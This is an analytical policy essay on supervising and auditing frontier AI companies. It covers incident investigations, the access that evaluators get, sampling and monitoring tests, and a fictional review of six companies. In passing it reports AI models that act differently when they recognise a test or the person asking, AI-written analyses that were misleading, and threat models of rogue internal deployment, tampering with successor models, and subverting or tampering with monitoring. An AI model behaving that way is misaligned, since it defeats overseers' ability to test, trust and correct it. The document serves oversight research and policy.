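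Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the web forum LessWrong noted several limits of the investigation, described in its full text. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they found gaps in the data, which suggests it was willing to help. But they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

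The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse it. OpenAI covered the cost of about $400,000. One of these models had played a minor part in the incident. METR found that at least one of the AI-written analyses was substantially misleading, though it had no specific evidence that this was intentional. A financial auditor would have a similar problem if they relied on the client's accounting department to summarise the ledgers.

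OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked. Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. One wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after an air accident, by law if necessary. Others replied that the report was still much better than an account by OpenAI alone. Both points are reasonable. The investigation added evidence that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained, but OpenAI controlled how much evidence the investigators saw.

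A month earlier, METR had described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. A deeper investigation could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. At OpenAI, METR could not run the most important model.

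### Supervision or "trust but verify"

Wills wants governments to supervise frontier developers. The law would allow a company to train models above a certain size only if it accepted supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could then use the same powers to obtain information as bank supervisors. At first they might only share good practices between companies. In an extreme case, they could revoke a company's licence.

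This would let officials learn about models a company uses internally but has not released. A system card usually comes with a release, so it may arrive too late to address the risk METR examined in its four-company review. Wills also argues that supervisors can adapt as the technology changes, whereas detailed rules quickly go out of date.

The Carnegie report gives more initial weight to the companies' own judgement. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then verify. Singer and colleagues argue that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Collecting evidence first is meant to make that choice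 easier.

Both sides want flexible rules and outside verification. They differ mainly over whether officials should have routine access to a company before anything seems wrong. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state is trusting companies first and verifying their claims later, if at all. England's experience with self-monitoring by water companies suggests that this order is risky. But a state with few AI specialists could not supervise these companies well straight away, and the reports it collects in the meantime may help it decide what to examine.

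Anthropic wants federal law to require a published framework, a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that large developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. That system addresses the main weakness of the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. The proposal leaves open who would pay the evaluator, and a fee from the developer would itself be a financial tie.

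OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* stresses that only the national government can contribute classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. An auditor without this intelligence and expertise might confirm that a company had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, but be unable to judge whether the company had asked the right questions.

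### Evaluators with desks and badges

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would have desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings, including what access the company had refused them, without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI, expressed support within hours. Hungary has proposed a similar arrangement for the EU, with official safety teams inside the companies.

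The right to report refused access is valuable because it lets others know when a company is keeping something secret. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Martino Lena points out that only days before making it, the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

Amodei's plan also lets Anthropic remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not merely unfavourable findings. Krywko quotes several critics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks any such right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since publishing a weakness in a company's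 security could help an attacker, but Amodei's plan lets the company decide what to remove.

Critics also worry that evaluators will grow too close to the staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge, go for drinks with employees on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Edwards calls the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". Resident inspectors at nuclear plants face the same risk, which rotation can reduce. Evaluators who kept away from staff might remain more independent, but Chiodo also says that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, and that they mainly need access to people.

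An evaluator could get unrepresentative results from an AI model even if every employee of its developer was honest, a problem bank examiners don't have. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the effect is harder to spot.

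Chiodo would sample models' behaviour when they have no sign that anyone is testing them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both random samples and targeted tests, much as supervisors combine random and targeted inspections.

### Secrets and scarce experts

Wills warns that anyone who holds AI companies' secrets becomes a target for hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A supervisor with files from every frontier developer would be a much more attractive target. Keeping the most sensitive material on the companies' premises would reduce the danger but give the companies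 more control over what examiners can use.

Few people are qualified to do this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Governments can rarely match the salaries AI companies offer, but Wills thinks they can attract some specialists by offering the chance to serve the public and real authority over important decisions.

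A small group of people already moves between companies, governments and research organisations. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services. A member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, and their moves are not evidence of bias, but they show how hard it would be to find reviewers who have never worked for a developer and don't expect to.

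Public bodies also use outside expertise. METR gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also receives free access to models from the companies it evaluates. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' fees, but it can't review their unreleased models without their cooperation. The AI Office can demand access by law, so it is better able to insist on seeing what a company would prefer to keep private.

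## Applying the methods to frontier AI developers

A reviewer with access to an AI company still has to decide what to check. Promises in safety frameworks are often too vague for the reviewer to tell whether the company has kept them, so the reviewer first has to turn them into specific tests.

### Turning a promise into tests

Supervisors could start with what a company does before its own staff and AI agents begin using a new model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage, often long before release. For example, a model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or tamper with its own successor. Apollo also argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem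 arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that when OpenAI deploys a model internally, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour. The document describes OpenAI's practices and is not its formal safety framework, but a reviewer can check it in the same way.

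Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess such a commitment. The simplest is to grade the company against the commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. This takes little effort, and outsiders can easily compare the grades with the published text. But "closely" sets no minimum, so a reviewer could pass a company that looks at its logs once a month.

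The reviewer can instead use a list of controls, which are specific measures that a company either has or lacks. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. If the aim is to keep the safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it and a quarterly review of possible threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. This list is much clearer than the original promise, but a company could name two people and still not have them do the monitoring.

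The most elaborate method is to grade how mature a process is, usually on five levels. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels when only one determines whether it complies. But maturity levels could be useful for comparing companies, as the ECB used its four levels of soundness to compare banks.

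A list of controls suits OpenAI's declaration best. It could produce six tests:

| Test | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know which models are in internal use? | Its own list, and logs from the servers that run the models | Every version in the logs is on the list |
| Did testing come before use? | Times of the test results and of first use | Testing finished first, or a senior manager approved an exception beforehand |
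| Did staff run the required tests on the right version? | Raw results, version numbers, and a few tests that the reviewer repeats | No required test is missing, and the repeated results fall within an agreed margin |
| Did someone with the power to stop the model decide to use it? | Decision record, and separate interviews with the decision-maker and a tester | The record predates first use, names the decision-maker and lists unresolved concerns |
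| Does the monitoring system notice what it should? | Known-case test | It catches at least 57 of 60 cases |
| Do staff act on its alerts? | Random sample of alerts | Staff handled all 299 alerts in the sample correctly and on time |

The pass marks are only examples. A supervisor would need to agree on the actual marks with technical specialists and publish them before the review. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their auditors could use those as lists of controls to check. But each company will write its own standards, so a control could pass under one company's standards and fail under another's.

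Passing all six tests would show that a company does what it declared, but it would take an adequacy review to show whether the alignment tests are good enough to find a dangerous model.

### An illustration with six companies

In this hypothetical example, a supervisor with a banking regulator's powers over the accord's six signatories begins a review on 1 March 2027. No American body has such powers over AI companies. All the results below are fictional, so the companies appear as A to F, in no particular order.

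#### Finding the outlier

The examiners spend two weeks on a desk check, reading the companies' current and earlier safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports and looking for dates that conflict. According to Company B's system card, alignment testing began in October, but one of its incident reports describes an agent using the same model in September. One of the documents may be wrong, or B may have run earlier tests without mentioning them. The examiners add this to their list of questions.

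They then spend four weeks on a thematic review, sending all six companies the same questionnaire. It defines internal use as starting when anyone outside the team that trained the model, including an AI agent, can give the model work. Without this definition, one company might count internal use from the first experiment and another from the day all its staff get access.

Each company lists the decisions it made over the past year to put a new version into internal use, and reports how many versions staff used before testing was complete. Five companies report exceptions, which average 4% of decisions. Company C reports 120 decisions and no exceptions. If C had the same exception rate as the others, and its decisions were independent, the chance of it having no exceptions would be 0.96¹²⁰, or about 0.7%.

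C may just be more careful. But Southern Water was staging tests when it reported the best compliance figures in its history, so an unusually good result deserves a closer look too.

#### Comparing the list with the logs

The examiners begin a three-week deep dive at C by asking the employee who compiles the list to demonstrate how a model gets onto it. The list comes from the safety team's database, which gains an entry only when somebody requests an assessment. A model that nobody assessed would never appear, so C would report a perfect record even if its staff often skipped the assessment. C answered the questionnaire honestly, but its answer provided no evidence of whether staff skipped assessments.

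The examiners then spend four weeks on site. They get read-only access to the logs of the servers that run C's models and find 131 versions, 11 more than on the list. Seven of the 11 are copies with trivial changes that did not need a new assessment. Coding agents had been using the other four, which nobody had assessed. The examiners tell C about these four immediately, without waiting for the final report.

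C therefore had 4 exceptions among 124 decisions, or about 3%, which is similar to the rates at the other companies. Its staff were no more careless than its competitors' staff, but its managers had no way of finding out about the lapses. The examiners also compare lists with logs at two other randomly chosen companies, because companies that report some exceptions may still be missing others.

The logs record when a model ran but not why somebody approved it, so the examiners pick a decision where testing had raised a concern and ask the tester and the manager separately what happened next. They compare both accounts with the decision record.

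Employees may hold back in such interviews. Homewood and colleagues list reasons including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and pay that depends on the company's success. The examiners therefore interview employees in private, and C confirms in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not apply to the interviews.

#### Deciding what to sample

The examiners next turn to the 120 decisions on C's list. Suppose they draw 30 files at random and find nothing wrong. If ten of the 120 decisions were bad, the chance of a clean sample would be 4.9%. If nine were bad, it would be 6.8%. The examiners can therefore rule out ten or more bad decisions with 95% confidence, but not nine.

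Nine bad decisions would be far too many if one of them concerned a dangerous model. If there were only one bad decision, the sample would have a 25% chance of including it. The examiners should therefore read the file on every major release. They could probably read the other files as well, since reading all 120 at four hours each would take three people four weeks.

Sampling makes more sense for records that nobody could read in full. Suppose C's monitoring system produced 40,000 alerts in the last quarter. If the examiners read 299 at random and staff handled all of them properly, they can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. But 1% of 40,000 is 400 alerts, so staff could still have mishandled several hundred. The examiners should also read all the most serious alerts, if there are few enough.

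#### Testing the monitoring system

To find out what the monitoring system misses, the examiners prepare 60 cases in which an agent does something it should not, and mix them with ordinary work. A script carries out harmless versions of these actions in an isolated copy of C's systems, using the same tools as C's agents. The examiners use a script, which always does the same thing, because a real AI model might behave better if it recognised a test.

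The system catches 56 of the 60 cases, one short of the pass mark. The score alone is weak evidence of a problem, because a system that catches 95% of such cases in the long run would still fail this test about 35% of the time. But three of the four misses involve the same tool, and the examiners find that its records never reach the monitoring system. This finding is more useful than the score, because C can fix the fault and the other companies can check for it.

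The examiners also record how long staff take to respond to the alerts. Only a senior manager knows when the test will take place, so the staff treat the alerts as real.

#### Findings with dates

The supervisor issues its findings on 7 June, 14 weeks after the review began. The ECB's on-site inspections alone take 29 weeks on average, so this timetable would be demanding.

| Finding at Company C | What C must achieve | Deadline | Check before closing it |
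|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used four models that nobody had assessed | Assess the models or withdraw them | 9 June | Read the results or confirm in the logs that the models have stopped running |
| The list leaves out models that nobody assessed | Compile the list from server logs | 21 June | Compare the list with the logs, and do so again in September |
| One tool is outside the monitoring system | Monitor the tool, and stop agents using it until then | 14 June | Run new cases through the tool |

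Each finding also names the person responsible and the model versions and systems the examiners looked at. If C replaces its monitoring system in July, the test results no longer apply, and C has to report the change.

Homewood and colleagues discuss whether a company should delay its work while it fixes such problems. It could carry on, or it could wait until it complies in a few key areas or in all areas. A complete halt gives the strongest incentive to comply, but it may encourage a hasty repair and would be very expensive even when the finding is trivial. In this case, the supervisor could let C continue its other work but forbid internal use of any more capable model until the list is reliable.

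The public report should come soon afterwards. OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but the contract or law should set a publication deadline so that a company can't postpone bad news by prolonging the repair. The report should also state what kind of evidence supports each conclusion. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it tried to indicate where its conclusions drew on internal documents, written answers or interviews that readers could not see.

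### How much access each step needs

The examiners at Company C could see far more than most AI evaluators can today. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can provide. At lower levels, the auditor has to trust more of what the company reports. Audits at higher levels require more time and access, and are meant to detect deliberate deception as well as mistakes.

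| Level | Time and access | Steps in the cycle it would permit | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, a few internal documents and some interviews | Desk check, questionnaire and basic tests of a model | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months; samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Deep dive, file review, repeats of some company tests and most known-case tests | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
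| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; any model, system, process or decision | Full comparison of lists with logs, and review of major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware, and inspections at short notice or none | The whole cycle, even at a company that is determined to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

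Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Writing in January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they called both dates uncertain.

The most serious finding at Company C would have been hard to make at AAL-2. A sample of the logs might have missed the four unassessed models, and a sample of decision files would have missed them because they had no decision files. But complete access to one set of logs is much easier to arrange than everything AAL-3 requires, so a supervisor could insist on full access for the few questions where an omission would be most dangerous and accept samples for the rest.

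Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Reviewing all six companies at AAL-2 would cost at least $6 million. The real figure may be much higher, since skilled-person reviews of British financial firms cost an average of £2.5 million each, even though those reviewers have established standards to work from.

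### What a contract can grant and what needs a law

Companies can give reviewers extensive access without any new law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

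A month later, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms cover the scope of the work, secure on-site workspace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. They also include cooling-off periods meant to limit movement between the assessor and the company.

Two of these projects could supply some of the evidence for the six tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team's work includes examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project that goes further than a compliance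 review by assessing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is easy to include in any contract, and it is valuable because readers can at least take the gap into account if a company withholds some records.

But a company that grants access voluntarily can decide how much to grant. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its promises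 under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The programme could satisfy the accord without meeting Altman's commitment, because the accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator and does not mention employee-level access.

A contract can set out which records a reviewer may see, who may talk to the reviewer, what the reviewer may publish and when the work must finish. It could even require the company to delay a model's release until it has fixed any serious problem the reviewer finds. But the reviewer would probably have to enforce that by suing a company whose cooperation it needs for future work.

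Enforcing any measure that a company opposes therefore requires a law. A law could give reviewers access after a company has refused, protect employees who speak to them, and let a supervisor fine the company or stop it from using a model. Only a law could impose the same terms on all six companies, including any unwilling to take part. Without one, the supervisor in the illustration could not have made C hand over its logs, and might never have found out why C's record was perfect.

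### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

The methods come mostly from industries with many firms, established standards and products that change slowly. Frontier AI differs in ways that make some methods easier to use and others much harder.

#### Few companies

With only six companies, a supervisor can review all of them and does not need a risk score to decide which to review. An average across six companies means very little, so the supervisor should score each one against fixed levels of practice. It also can't rely on anonymity as the ECB did, because six companies are too easy to identify.

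It would also be difficult to find out whether the reviews work, because there are so few frontier AI developers. The Gujarat experiment compared new and old audit terms at 473 plants. If a supervisor assigned new terms to three of six AI companies at random and all three then did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The supervisor could learn more by randomising within companies, for example by choosing at random which decisions to check in advance and comparing them with the rest.

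#### Unsettled standards

Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. A supervisor can avoid part of this problem by starting with compliance, checking each company against its own promises under a common set of definitions. Judging adequacy is much harder. Experts can say whether a company ran its alignment tests, but they do not agree on which results would make a model safe enough to use.

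The industry may try to regulate itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American securities firms fund to regulate themselves. Such a body could write common standards faster than a legislature. But the companies would be setting their own standards, so a public authority should have to approve those standards, as the SEC does for the securities industry.

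#### Models that change within weeks

A company with 120 covered decisions a year puts a new version into use about every three days, or around 32 during the 14 weeks of the illustrated review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each conclusion should come with a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold.

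A supervisor can check different things on different schedules. An annual review may be enough for matters that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release. A major new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software could compare the developer's list of models with its server logs every day, although someone would also have to test that software.

Homewood and colleagues note that employees may behave better when they expect a review. This is a drawback of reviews at regular intervals, but it can be an advantage when a release triggers the review, because staff will then be most careful when the risk is high. Companies are likely to resist a review that could delay the release.

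#### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a sewage works cannot do when an inspector samples it. Supervisors can rely less on staged tests by examining logs of ordinary work and by using scripts, as in the illustration, to test the monitoring system.

But evaluators still have to test the model itself to find out how it would behave in a dangerous situation, and they have no dependable way to stop it from recognising the test. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko. Until someone solves this problem, a supervisor should treat good behaviour in a test as weak evidence and require safeguards that would still work if the model behaved badly.

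#### Scarce examiners

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that could review AI companies, and rate none of them highly on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. The large accounting firms know how to run a review but have little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review, with specialists as subcontractors.

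Combined teams make better use of the available experts but do not create more. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could make the two companies easier to compare but leaves fewer qualified people to recheck METR's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the question is a good one.

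The shortage of experts has no quick remedy, and some companies and politicians may not trust the experts who are available. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about risks from AI. A supervisor could answer some of this criticism by using evaluators with different backgrounds, publishing their conflicts of interest and having a second team repeat part of the work.

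#### Secrets worth stealing

Reviewers can also become a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe someone who found a weakness in the bank Capital One's cloud storage during a compliance review and later used it to get customers' data.

Other industries have already dealt with this problem, so the adaptation is fairly simple. Reviewers can read the most sensitive material in a secure room at the company, with read-only access, while software records every file they open. Each reviewer can see only what their task requires. But the company controls the room and can see what interests the reviewers, so they should request some irrelevant files along with the important ones and keep their own record of every request the company refuses.

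### What to borrow and what to change

| Method | What to borrow | What to change for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Desk check | Compare declarations with outside evidence and look for contradictions | Compare each safety framework with earlier versions, and check the dates in system cards against incident reports |
| Thematic review | Ask every company the same questions and verify the answers | Review all six companies, define terms such as internal use, and score against fixed levels instead of an average |
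| Deep dive | Trace one practice from the written rule to the outcome | Investigate a suspiciously perfect record as well as a bad one, and finish within weeks |
| On-site inspection | Interview people separately and search the records directly | Compare the company's list of models with complete server logs, in a secure room |
| File review | Test the list for omissions and choose files at random | Read every major release decision, and sample only high-volume records such as alerts |
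| Known-case test | Measure how many prepared cases a control misses | Use scripts to test monitoring; no reliable method exists yet for models that recognise tests |
| Follow-up of findings | Give each finding a deadline, a responsible person and a check before closing it | Tie each finding to particular versions and systems, and test again after a major change |
| Outside reviewers | Let the supervisor choose the reviewer and have another team repeat part of the work | Combine auditors with AI specialists, and guarantee their access by law |
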